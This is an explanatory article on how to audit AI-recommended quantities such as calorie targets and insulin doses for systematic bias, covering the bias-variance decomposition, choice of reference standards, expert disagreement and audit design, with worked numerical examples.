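# Checking AI-recommended numbers for systematic bias against professional standards

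## What does it mean for an AI's numbers to be biased?

People now ask AI systems to recommend quantities such as calorie targets, drug doses, interest rates and engineering margins. Most such quantities have a professional standard, which may be a formula, a rule, expert judgement or a direct measurement. An AI's numbers are biased, in the statistical sense, if on average they fall above or below that standard. Numbers can also miss the standard without being consistently too high or too low, because the language models behind chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Telling bias from this variation requires repeating questions and comparing the average answer with the standard.

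Suppose a 30-year-old woman who is 165 cm tall, weighs 65 kg and exercises moderately asks a chatbot how many calories a day will keep her weight steady. She asks ten times, each time in a new conversation, and gets 1,650, 1,700, 1,750, 1,800, 1,800, 1,800, 1,850, 1,850, 1,900 and 1,900 kcal. The answers vary around an average of 1,800. A dietitian's formula gives about 2,100 for her. All ten answers are lower than that, and an eleventh would probably be close to 1,800 too.

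The woman and her question make up one *case*, and each fresh answer is a *run*. The *reference standard* is the number or range an auditor compares the AI's answer with, here the dietitian's 2,100 kcal. The *signed difference* is the AI's value minus the reference value, which ranges from −450 kcal for the lowest answer to −200 kcal for the highest. The *bias* is the average signed difference, here −300 kcal. The *run-to-run variation* is the spread of the answers around their own average. More runs would make the estimate of the bias more precise but would not reduce the bias.

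Metrologists, who study measurement, subtract in the same order. The international vocabulary of metrology, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement error* as "measured quantity value minus a reference quantity value" and *bias* as the estimate of a systematic measurement error. From here on, a negative difference means that the AI's number was lower than the standard. Some studies subtract in the opposite order, so their figures appear here with the signs reversed.

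*Dietary guidance for pregnant women using DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0*, which tested models that are now old, compared the energy in ChatGPT's diet plans with the estimated requirement for nine combinations of pregnancy stage and physical activity. For a highly active woman in early pregnancy, the plan provided 1,931.9 kcal against a requirement of 2,628.0, a signed difference of −696 kcal. For a mildly active woman at the same stage, the difference was −103 kcal. All nine differences are negative, and they average −309 kcal. If ChatGPT's plans were as likely to be too high as too low, all nine would be too low about once in 500 tries.

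With one plan per case, though, nobody can tell how much a second plan for the same woman would have differed from the first. This gap is common. *Internal Consistency Does Not Validate an LLM-Assisted Nutrition Pipeline* describes a targeted search of the medical literature for reliability studies of nutrient estimation. The search returned seven records, none of which measured whether a model gave consistent estimates when the same input was repeated.

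### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a piece of a number) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. The software then usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to those probabilities. Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so a small early difference can grow. If one run describes the woman as lightly active and another as moderately active, they will produce different calorie targets even if the arithmetic is correct in both.

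A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, which should make every run identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to the servers. Computers round as they add, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the number of requests the server is handling at once. In the company's experiment, 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. At temperatures above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these small numerical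 differences had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The differences will therefore not change a calorie figure that the model is almost certain to write, but they can easily change which figure it writes when two are almost equally likely.

Users cannot always choose the temperature. *Text-based nutrient estimation by large language models* set it at 0.2 for eight of nine models, but the ninth, Kimi, required 1.0. The free chatbot websites that Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026) used in *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators* did not let users set it.

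Rewording a question can change a model's answer more than asking the same question again. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* put the same rating questions to models repeatedly. In the median model, all valid answers to a prompt were identical for 71% of prompts. Yet the study's results under one wording correlated at only 0.53, on average, with its results under another, and its English and Chinese results correlated at 0.56. The study tested ratings, not doses or calories, but the same caution applies to those numbers. Ten matching answers to one phrasing are weak evidence of what a user who phrases the question differently will get.

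Account history works in a similar way. A chatbot may add notes from earlier conversations to the text the model receives, in which case the second request is not a true repeat of the first, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. Çalık and colleagues avoided this by opening a new account for every diet plan. Photographs add another source of variation. In *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) sent each of 40 meal photos to two models 60 times and found that answers varied both for a single photo and between two photos of the same meal.

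A test on a diabetes blog illustrates both centre and spread. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* (2026) reports the results of sending 13 food photos more than 500 times each to each of four models, at the lowest randomness setting available. One photo showed a cheese sandwich with 40 g of carbohydrate, according to the bread packet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 28 g in all 510 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3% of the average. GPT-5.4's answers averaged about 74 g and varied widely. For a photo of paella, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers ranged from 55 to 484 g.

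A careful user who repeated the sandwich question would have found Claude's answers reassuring, but would still have been 12 g out. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this problem with a shooting target seen from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is hidden. A viewer can see how scattered the shots are, but not whether they are centred on the bull's-eye.

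### The error equation

One equation connects the two faults. Call the signed difference of a single run d, the bias b, and whatever is left over e, so that d = b + e. Squaring gives d² = b² + 2be + e². Now average over many runs. The middle term disappears, because the leftovers average zero by construction, and the average of e² is the variance, the usual measure of spread. Hence:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

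Kahneman describes mean squared error as "bias-squared plus noise-squared". In the ten calorie answers above, the squared bias is 90,000 and the variance, or squared noise, is 6,000. Their sum, 96,000, equals the average of the ten squared differences.

Two hypothetical models are compared against the same standard of 2,100 kcal. The first always answers 1,800, so its bias is −300, its variance is zero, and its mean squared error is 90,000. The second model's answers are centred on 2,100 with a standard deviation of 300, so its bias is zero, and its variance and mean squared error are both 90,000. Although the two mean squared errors are equal, averaging several answers reduces only the second model's error, because averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged.

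| Runs averaged | Typical error, model always 300 kcal low | Typical error, centred model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 kcal | 300 kcal |
| 4 | 300 kcal | 150 kcal |
| 25 | 300 kcal | 60 kcal |
| 100 | 300 kcal | 30 kcal |

(Typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error.)

Lowering the temperature is no substitute for averaging a model's answers, because it can reduce variance while increasing bias. For example, a model might answer 1,800 kcal 60% of the time and 2,400 kcal 40% of the time at temperature 1. Against a standard of 2,100 kcal, its bias is −60 and its variance is 86,400. At temperature zero, it answers 1,800 every time, so the variance falls to zero but the bias grows to −300. The mean squared error is 90,000 in both settings, so the answers look more dependable at temperature zero but are no closer to the standard.

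Asking for several estimates in one message does not reliably reduce error either. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models give five estimates in a single response. These estimates are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in view. In one experiment on probability problems, asking the model to attach weights to its estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

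In *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, Dobrowolski (2026) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.5, for a 35-day meal plan of 2,000 kcal a day. The days averaged 1,711 kcal, with a standard deviation of 169, which measures variation between days of one plan rather than between runs. A person who followed the plan would average out the higher and lower days but still finish the five weeks about 10,000 kcal below the target.

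### Why direction matters

Squaring an error removes its sign, which often determines who is harmed. Suppose 10,000 people each put the calorie question once to the two invented models. The first tells all of them to eat 300 kcal too little. The second tells about half to eat too much and half too little. If its answers follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six gets a target more than 300 kcal too low, so the second model isn't safe either. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average across users, but this doesn't help someone who asked once. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) quotes the book by Kahneman and his co-authors as saying that errors "add up; they do not cancel out". Users of the second model can discover the problem by asking again or comparing answers with a friend, because the answers will differ. These checks won't reveal the first model's error, because it gives everybody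 the same number.

Overestimates and underestimates can also cause quite different harms. People with diabetes who inject insulin at meals match the dose to the carbohydrate, and Diabettech's calculations assume one unit for every 10 g. At that ratio, Claude's 12 g underestimate for the sandwich means 1.2 units too little insulin, which leaves blood sugar high. GPT-5.4's 34 g overestimate means 3.4 units too much, which can push blood sugar dangerously low. Diabettech describes bias as a chronic risk and variability as an acute one. The distinction is useful but a little too neat, because even without variability, GPT-5.4's average error for that sandwich exceeds the two units that Diabettech counts as clinically significant.

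A bias near zero doesn't rule out systematic error, because overestimates in some cases can cancel underestimates in others. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) tested recent models on meal photos from a feeding trial in which researchers had weighed the food. Every model overestimated intake on days when people ate little and underestimated it on days when they ate a lot. The signed error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points with each doubling of true intake.

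### Bias and unfairness

In everyday talk about AI, bias usually means unfair treatment of a group. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* uses the word this way when it describes insurers checking algorithms for favouritism by age, race or gender. Statistical bias need not involve groups. A model that sets everyone's calorie target 300 kcal too low is biased, even though the error is the same 300 kcal for everyone.

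Both senses of bias apply when the average error differs between groups. A bias of −300 kcal could be the average of −100 for men and −500 for women, and a bias of zero could be the average of +300 for one group and −300 for the other. A model can produce such a gap even if it has no information about who belongs to which group. If it pulls all its estimates toward a typical meal, as the models in the feeding trial did, it will overestimate for a group that eats less than average and underestimate for one that eats more. To find the gap, an auditor has to compute the bias separately for each group, as auditors of loan pricing do when they check whether a model quotes one group a higher rate than another for the same risk.

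## What should count as the right number?

The size and even the direction of an AI's bias depend on the standard an auditor picks. In *Accuracy of Predictive Formulas vs. Indirect Calorimetry in Estimating Energy Needs*, two common formulas put intensive-care patients' typical energy needs at 1,765 and 1,812 kcal a day. Indirect calorimetry, which calculates energy use from the gases a person breathes in and out, gave 1,470 kcal for the same patients, who actually received 1,080. An AI's recommendation of 1,500 kcal would be 265 to 312 kcal too low by the formulas, 30 too high by calorimetry and 420 too high by the hospital's practice.

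An auditor can take the standard from a written rule, a formula, one expert, a panel of experts or a later measurement. All of these contain errors, and an auditor who doesn't allow for them will attribute them to the AI.

### Rules and formulas

A written rule is easy to apply, but many rules state limits rather than targets. If a drug label allows at most 4 g a day, an answer of 3 g differs from the limit by −1 g but may still be right. Averaging such differences would make any model that stays below the limits look biased. The auditor can instead measure how often the AI exceeds a limit and by how much. To find out whether the AI's doses are too low within the permitted range, the auditor needs another standard, such as the doses experts would choose.

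Other rules do state targets but don't account for most of the differences between people. One rule of thumb multiplies body weight in kilograms by 25 or 30 kcal. *New insights into total and resting energy expenditure* tested both versions on 20 cancer survivors, who burned an average of 2,467 kcal a day. Multiplying by 25 gave an average of 2,062 kcal, about 400 too low, and multiplying by 30 gave 2,475, almost exactly right. But multiplying by 30 came within 10% of the measured value for only 35% of the people.

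Formulas use more information. The current energy equations for the United States and Canada come from the National Academies' *Dietary Reference Intakes for Energy* (2023). For an active woman aged 19 or over, the daily requirement in kcal is:

710.25 − 7.01 × age + 6.54 × height + 12.34 × weight

Age is in years, height in centimetres and weight in kilograms. The other three activity levels have their own coefficients. For the 30-year-old woman in the calorie example, who is 165 cm tall and weighs 65 kg, the table compares the result at each of the four activity levels with the chatbot's average answer of 1,800 kcal.

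| Activity level | Requirement by the equation | Signed difference of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 2,080 kcal | −280 kcal |
| Low active | 2,244 kcal | −444 kcal |
| Active | 2,381 kcal | −581 kcal |
| Very active | 2,614 kcal | −814 kcal |

The woman said she exercises moderately, which could mean "low active" or "active". The apparent bias changes by 137 kcal depending on which category the auditor chooses.

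The equations also have a published prediction error. The National Academies' committee fitted them to measurements made with doubly labelled water, the benchmark method for energy use in daily life. A person drinks water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and urine samples over one to two weeks show how fast each leaves the body. The difference between the two rates shows how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and therefore how much energy they burned. For someone of average age, height and weight who wasn't in the committee's data, the prediction has a standard error of 241 kcal a day for women and 342 for men. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a woman with a predicted requirement of 2,281 kcal a day could plausibly need between about 1,810 and 2,750.

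A difference of −300 kcal for one woman is therefore weak evidence that the AI is wrong about her. But the formula can still be a good standard for auditing recommendations to many women, because its errors largely cancel in the average. In the committee's data, the average error for women was less than 1 kcal, and for 100 similar women the standard error of the average would be about 24 kcal.

The errors stop cancelling when the audit's cases differ from the people whose data the formula was based on. The committee left out athletes, people with many chronic diseases and older adults living in institutions. In *Nutrition Intervention Informed by Indirect Calorimetry Compared to Predictive Equations*, equations overestimated the resting energy use of older rehabilitation patients by about 280 kcal a day. In *Validity of predictive equations for total energy expenditure against doubly labeled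 water* (Prado-Nóvoa, Howard and colleagues, 2024), all ten prediction methods gave averages that were too low for 56 healthy adults, some of whom walked or ran more than 120 km a week. The best method was within 10% of the measured value for only 43% of them. Compared with these predictions, an AI that gave these adults correct targets would appear to set them too high.

The choice of formula can determine whether an AI's numbers look too high or too low for the same group of people. *Development of a new equation and validation of earlier resting energy expenditure* applied about 20 formulas to adults in Tehran, whose measured resting energy use averaged 1,538 kcal. The formulas' averages ranged from 1,273 to 1,709 kcal. An AI that averaged 1,500 kcal would have a bias of +227 kcal against the lowest formula and −209 kcal against the highest. Auditors should therefore choose the formula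 before they see the AI's answers, and report whether a second formula changes the result.

### How much experts disagree

Where no formula fits, the standard is usually someone's judgement. *Validity of an AI-Assisted Dietary Recording Application for Family-Based Nutritional Management* used a single dietitian with 13 years' experience, who estimated the energy in photographed meals without seeing the app's results. This kept the app from influencing her, but it could not show whether a difference between their estimates came from the app or from her own tendency to guess high or low.

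That tendency can be large, as Daniel Kahneman found at an insurance company in 2015. Insurance Thought Leadership recounts that 48 underwriters set prices for the same cases. The cases were routine for these specialists, who insured financial firms against fraud, according to Kahneman's account in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). To measure disagreement, Kahneman took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The typical figure was 55%; the company's executives had expected about 10%, Kahneman told Contagious, a marketing magazine.

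Insurance Thought Leadership gives an example in which two underwriters set premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, a difference of $7,200, or 55% of their average. An AI that quoted the average, $13,100, would seem $3,600 too high compared with the first premium and $3,600 too low compared with the second. If premiums followed a bell curve, a typical gap of 55% would imply a standard deviation of about half the average premium.

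Doctors disagree about insulin too, sometimes about whether a patient needs more or less. In *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes*, Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018) gave 26 doctors the same three weeks of glucose and insulin-pump records for 15 patients. Pairs of doctors agreed on whether to raise, lower or keep a pump setting only 41% to 46% of the time, depending on the setting. In about a tenth of comparisons, one doctor raised the insulin and the other lowered it. Senior doctors agreed no more than trainees did, and colleagues at the same centre agreed only about half the time. In a follow-up with 17 doctors from 11 countries, Nimri, Oron and colleagues (2022) found that the sizes of the doctors' changes differed by 15% to 24% on average.

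Professionals disagree partly because they use different methods, even for the same patient. In *Estimating energy requirements in hospitalised underweight and obese patients requiring nutritional support* (Judges, Knight and colleagues, 2012), 672 British dietitians considered the same two patients. For the underweight patient, dietitians who multiplied body weight by a calorie figure arrived at significantly lower requirements than those who used equations. The calorie figure also varies. In *Effect of Caloric Intake 25 or 30 kcal/kg/day on the Glycemic Control*, 77 doctors described what they prescribed for overweight patients with type 2 diabetes. About 77% prescribed 25 to 30 kcal per kilogram of ideal body weight a day, 18% prescribed less and 5% prescribed 30 or more. For a patient with an ideal weight of 60 kg, the 25 to 30 kcal range alone covers 1,500 to 1,800 kcal a day.

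### What averaging experts can fix

A panel's average is more reliable than one expert's answer, but a small panel still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If experts' targets for a case have a standard deviation of 250 kcal, the mean of n experts has a standard error of 250/√n, or about 112 kcal for five experts. Roughly 95% of five-expert panels would have a mean within about 220 kcal (1.96 × 112) of the average for the whole profession. An apparent AI bias smaller than that may therefore be due to the choice of experts. Reducing this margin to 100 kcal would take about 24 experts.

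This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the standard deviation. An auditor who has to estimate it from the same five answers should use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which raises the threshold from 220 to about 310 kcal.

Adding cases averages out only some of the disagreement between experts. If experts differ for reasons specific to each case, using 40 cases reduces the standard error of the panel's overall average from 112 to about 18 kcal. But if each expert consistently sets high or low targets, the standard error stays at 112 kcal when the same five people judge all 40 cases. Real panels probably fall somewhere in between, and comparing the experts' averages over all the cases shows roughly where.

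Averaging does not reduce an error that all the experts share. If every dietitian has learned a formula that is 150 kcal too high, the mean of five dietitians will be 150 kcal too high, and so will the mean of 500. *Assessment of registered dietitians' ability to estimate resting and total energy expenditure* found both a shared error and wide disagreement. Dietitians overestimated the energy needs of two liver-cancer patients by more than 10% overall, while their individual answers varied widely.

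### Building a panel

Panel members should answer without seeing the AI's number or one another's. If they confer first, a confident member can influence the rest, and five answers may contain little more information than one. In *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort*, three doctors read the same X-rays in separate sessions, and the average of their readings became the standard for the AI.

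It is also worth asking each expert about some cases twice. *Noise*, an article for executives about inconsistent judgement, reports that professionals often contradict their own earlier answers when they see the same data again. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compared two X-ray views of children's hips, had four readers measure every image twice, at least four weeks apart, so that they would be unlikely to remember their first answers.

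The experts also need the same information and the same goal as the AI. The National Academies define the estimated energy requirement as the intake predicted to keep an adult in energy balance. If a dietitian uses that definition but the AI assumes the user wants to lose weight, a difference of −500 kcal reflects their different goals. Nimri and colleagues avoided such mismatches in 2018 by giving every doctor the same files and answer form.

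A form that requires a number also prevents the bias that can arise when experts choose whether to give one. In *Domain-Dependent Performance of Human Experts and AI Systems in Pediatric Menu Evaluation*, AI systems estimated the energy content of children's menus in 61 of 84 assessments, but nutrition specialists did so in only 8 of 116. The specialists' average error was smaller, at 148 kcal compared with 260 kcal for the AI systems, but the few who gave a figure may have been the most confident or had the easiest menus.

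Experts should give an acceptable range as well as a best figure. Two dietitians who choose 2,000 and 2,200 kcal may both accept anything from 1,900 to 2,300, so neither would object to an AI's 2,100. If their ranges do not overlap, they disagree about the patient or the method, and the average of their best figures may be a number that neither would accept.

Experts' estimates can agree much more closely when the experts settle on working rules beforehand. In *Improvement of Methodology for Manual Energy Intake Estimation From Passive Capture Devices*, nutritionists estimated what people ate from images taken by a wearable camera. After they adopted common practices, the gap between their estimates fell from about 278 to about 40 kcal a day. But a mistake in the common rules would affect everyone's estimates, so closer agreement alone does not show that the estimates became more accurate.

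If the answers still differ widely, a discussion or another expert can establish whether somebody misread the case. Whoever adjudicates should not know the AI's number. The auditor should keep the original answers, because the settled figure doesn't show how far apart the experts were.

The person who wrote the reference answer should not grade the AI, because they may treat any departure from that answer as a mistake. AI graders need a similar precaution. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, no model graded answers from its own model family. The judges' agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the study notes that such agreement does not show the verdicts are correct.

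### Does the AI fit in with the experts?

Experts disagree, so it is unfair to expect an AI to match their average exactly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed comparing the AI with each expert in turn. The auditor leaves out one expert and checks whether the AI or that expert is closer to the remaining ones. For numbers, the distance is the root mean squared difference from the remaining experts' answers.

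In one case, three experts recommend 2,000, 2,100 and 2,400 kcal. The table gives the distances calculated for each expert and for two hypothetical AIs.

| Expert left out | Expert's distance | AI answering 2,050 | AI answering 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kcal | 292 | 250 | 474 |
| 2,100 kcal | 224 | 250 | 447 |
| 2,400 kcal | 354 | 50 | 255 |

The AI that answers 2,050 is closer than two of the three experts, and the AI that answers 1,800 is closer than one. The full test repeats this comparison over 50 to 100 cases with at least three experts. It then checks statistically whether the AI is closer than each expert often enough, with a small allowance for the AI because its answers are cheaper. The AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of the experts. At least one of the now-old models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed on nine of their ten datasets.

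Their test requires the same experts to answer every case, which busy professionals often cannot do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. For each case, its procedure draws a few human answers at random, replaces one with the AI's and measures how agreement within the group changes. By default, the AI passes if it raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. About 100 cases are often enough for the test. With the best prompts, models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The main experiments used categories and rating scales, not quantities such as doses.

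Some versions of the comparison with experts are much easier to pass. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborns, lists one that only requires the AI to outperform at least one human rater, who could be the worst. In 2018, Nimri and colleagues required dosing software to agree with doctors more than doctors agreed with each other in the quarter of pairs with the least agreement. This requirement is easier to meet when doctors disagree more.

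Medical researchers also test whether an AI is *interchangeable* with a human reader. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients*, for example, compared the disagreement between AI and human heart measurements with the disagreement among the humans. One version of this test takes the average squared difference between the AI's and an expert's measurements and subtracts the average squared difference between two experts' measurements. A result of zero or less means replacing an expert with the AI adds no disagreement.

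A consistently biased AI can achieve that result. Suppose the experts' targets vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 250 kcal, and the AI always answers b kcal below that average. The squared difference averages 2 × 250² between two experts and 250² + b² between the AI and an expert. Subtracting the first from the second gives b² − 250², which is zero when b is 250, so an AI that sets every target 250 kcal too low counts as interchangeable with the experts.

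The leave-one-out test has the same weakness. In a large panel with the same spread, an AI that is always 100 kcal low is closer to the panel's average than a randomly chosen expert about 69% of the time, which is enough to pass. In both tests, the AI's low variation makes up for its bias. An auditor who uses either test should also report the average signed difference from the panel.

Low variation is common in language models. NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a 2025 study in which models repeated their decisions on identical scenarios far more consistently than people did, but often reacted more sharply than people to small changes in the scenario. Comparisons between models and people need care, because running one model 48 times is like having one underwriter price the same case 48 times. Disagreement among different models is the closer counterpart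 to disagreement among underwriters.

### When the whole profession is wrong

Comparing an AI with experts cannot reveal an error that all the experts share. In the table above, if a measurement later showed that the patient needed 1,800 kcal, the AI that answered 1,800 would have been exactly right despite scoring worse than two of the three experts. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) estimates how often an AI would match a future expert reader, but describes a match as "not a claim that either party is biologically correct".

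Professional standards have themselves been biased before. According to the National Academies, the international energy requirements for infants published in 1985 were based on studies of what infants ate, which tend to overestimate energy needs. The 2004 revision used doubly labelled water and arrived at significantly lower requirements. An AI that gave the lower figures in the 1990s would have looked biased when checked against the 1985 standard.

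Measurements also have limits. Doubly labelled water measures the energy a person burned over one or two weeks, which equals the energy they require only if their weight is stable. A growing child needs more than they burn, and an adult who wants to lose weight should eat less. Outcomes such as recovery or loan repayment are even harder to use as a standard, because they result from the dose or interest rate that somebody chose and seldom show what would have happened with the AI's number.

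Measuring every case is often too expensive, but measuring a random subset can reveal the experts' shared error. If a panel averages 150 kcal above the measured values in 30 cases, and the AI averages 180 kcal below the panel, the AI is only about 30 kcal below the measurements. This correction is uncertain. If the gap between panel and measurement has a standard deviation of 240 kcal from case to case, the 95% interval for the panel's error runs from about 64 to 236 kcal, and the AI's true bias could be from about −116 to +56 kcal.

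## How is bias separated from random variation?

An average difference of −300 kcal may arise because the model recommends too little for nearly everyone, because the audit happens to include a few patients for whom it recommends far too little, or because a few answers came out low by chance. An auditor can distinguish these causes by giving the model many cases and asking about each one several times.

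### Designing the audit

An auditor first chooses the cases, because the result applies only to cases like them. To learn how a chatbot sets calorie targets for adults in general, the auditor needs adults of varied age, weight and activity, if possible drawn at random from real records. Forty similar office workers would show only how the chatbot sets targets for people like them. The auditor also needs to set the reference value for each case before the model answers.

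The auditor then sends each case to the model several times, each time in a new conversation and with the settings ordinary users get. Each case needs at least two runs, because with only one, run-to-run variation can't be separated from the differences between cases. On a task where models listed unusual uses of plastic bottles, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 11% to 34% of all variation was between answers from the same model to the same prompt.

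The auditor also needs several wordings of the question, all asking for the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using AI to rate language learners' writing, suggests six to ten, with two experts confirming beforehand that they are equivalent. Adding "I'd like to slim down a little" would make it a different question. The auditor should also count refusals and unreadable answers, because if a model refuses the hardest cases, the average covers only the easier ones.

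Each model gets its own analysis, because opposite biases would cancel in a pooled average. Three models are also too few to represent models in general. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Models can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time but matched other AI judges 76% of the time.

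### Three parts of a difference

For run r of case i, the signed difference d has three parts:

d(i, r) = b + c(i) + e(i, r)

- The bias, b, is the average over all cases of the kind audited and all runs.
- The case-specific deviation, c(i), is how far the model's average answer on case i departs from that bias. If the bias is −300 kcal and the model averages −500 for a tall labourer, his deviation is −200. It stays the same however often the auditor asks about him, and it averages zero across cases.
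- The run-to-run variation, e(i, r), is whatever remains in a single answer. It averages zero within each case.

The error equation grouped the last two terms, c and e, as variance. They need separating because extra runs average out only e, and averaging out c requires more cases.

An invented audit with four cases and three runs of each shows how to estimate all three. The entries are signed differences in kcal.

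| Case | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −800 | −600 | −400 | −600 | 40,000 |
| B | −300 | −500 | −400 | −400 | 10,000 |
| C | −200 | 0 | −400 | −200 | 40,000 |
| D | +200 | −300 | +100 | 0 | 70,000 |

The estimated bias is −300 kcal, the average of the four case averages. Averaging the last column gives a run variance of 40,000, or a standard deviation of 200 kcal.

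The variance of the four case averages, 66,667, includes both the case variance and some run-to-run variance. Averaging three runs leaves a third of the run variance, or 13,333. Subtracting this gives a case variance of 53,333, or a standard deviation of about 231 kcal. With few cases, the subtraction can give a negative number, which is usually reported as zero.

Part of the case variance may come from the reference standard. If a single dietitian set each reference value, and her targets vary around those her colleagues would choose with a standard deviation of 150 kcal, that variation accounts for 22,500 of the 53,333 kcal². A second dietitian's targets for the same cases can reveal this, but repeated queries to the model can't.

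The case-specific deviations may also follow a pattern, as they did when models overestimated small intakes and underestimated large ones from meal photos. Kishore built such a pattern into simulated scores for 120 written requests. The AI scores matched the human average almost exactly, correlated with it at 0.88, and agreed closely from run to run. But relative to the human scores, they rose by 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of text length. This bias appeared only when the differences between AI and human scores were compared with text length. The equivalent check for calorie targets is to plot each case's average difference against the patient's weight, age and activity.

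An auditor who tries enough characteristics will, by chance, find one that seems to matter. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) deals with this by looking for patterns in one part of the data and checking them in the rest. This check is strict enough to miss many real patterns. In simulations with 55 to 80 examples in each part, it confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time.

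### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the disagreement among professionals in a similar way. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies their terms to cancer doctors who outline tumours on scans. *Level noise* means that some doctors draw consistently larger outlines than others. *Pattern noise* means that doctors respond differently to particular kinds of tumour. *Occasion noise* comes from passing influences such as fatigue. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count it as part of pattern noise, so total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

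Occasion noise corresponds to run-to-run variation, and the rest of pattern noise, which is stable, corresponds to case-specific deviation. A single model has no level noise, because level noise requires several judges. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes a table with a row for each judge and a column for each case. A judge's level is the average of their row, and level noise is the standard deviation of those averages. A model's bias is its level minus the reference standard, so three models with biases of −300, −100 and +100 kcal have a level noise of 200 kcal.

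Level noise can be calculated without a reference standard, so it can't reveal a bias that all the models share.

### How precise is the estimated bias?

With R runs of a case, the case average has a variance equal to the case variance plus the run variance divided by R. Averaging over n independent cases divides the whole by n, so the standard error of the bias is:

√(case variance / n + run variance / (n × R))

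Suppose the standard deviation is 200 kcal between cases and 300 kcal between runs. The variances are then 40,000 and 90,000.

| Cases | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 114 kcal |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 70 kcal |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 57 kcal |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 36 kcal |

Forty answers spread over 40 cases give a smaller standard error than 100 answers spread over 10 cases, even though runs vary more than cases in this example. This is because the number of cases divides both terms of the formula, while the number of runs divides only the second. With 10 cases, the standard error cannot fall below 63 kcal, however many runs are added.

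For a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies the standard error by 1.96, or by somewhat more when there are few cases (2.26 for 10 cases, 2.02 for 40). The margin of error is about 158 kcal for 10 cases run 10 times each and 115 kcal for 40 cases run once each. A measured bias of −150 kcal could therefore be due to chance with the 10 cases but probably not with the 40, even though the 10 cases produce 100 answers and the 40 cases produce only 40.

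### More cases or more runs?

The benefit of repetition depends on the ratio of the two variances. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this benefit for 16 models on 99 programming problems, each run five times under two prompts. Models mostly passed a problem every time or failed it every time, so there was little run-to-run variation to remove. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. In the calorie example, the runs vary more, so unlimited repetition would reduce the standard error from 114 to 63 and narrow the interval by 45%.

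In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested the same choice on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls on new questions first and then on new wordings.

These comparisons treat cases as free. A case may need a dietitian's judgement or a laboratory measurement, while another run costs a few cents. Zhou and colleagues give a rule for this situation. The best number of runs per case is:

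√((run variance × cost of a case) / (case variance × cost of a run))

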